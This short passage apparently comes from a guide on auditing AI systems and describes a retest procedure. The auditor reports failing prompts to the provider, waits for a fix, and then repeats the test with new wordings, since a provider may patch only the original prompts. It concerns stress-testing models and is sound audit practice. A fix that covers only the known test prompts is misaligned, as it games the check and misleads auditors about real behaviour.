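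The auditor can create this evidence by sending the provider the prompts and answers, allowing time for a fix, and then repeating the test. The second round should include new wordings of the same requests, because the provider may have fixed only the answers to the original prompts.
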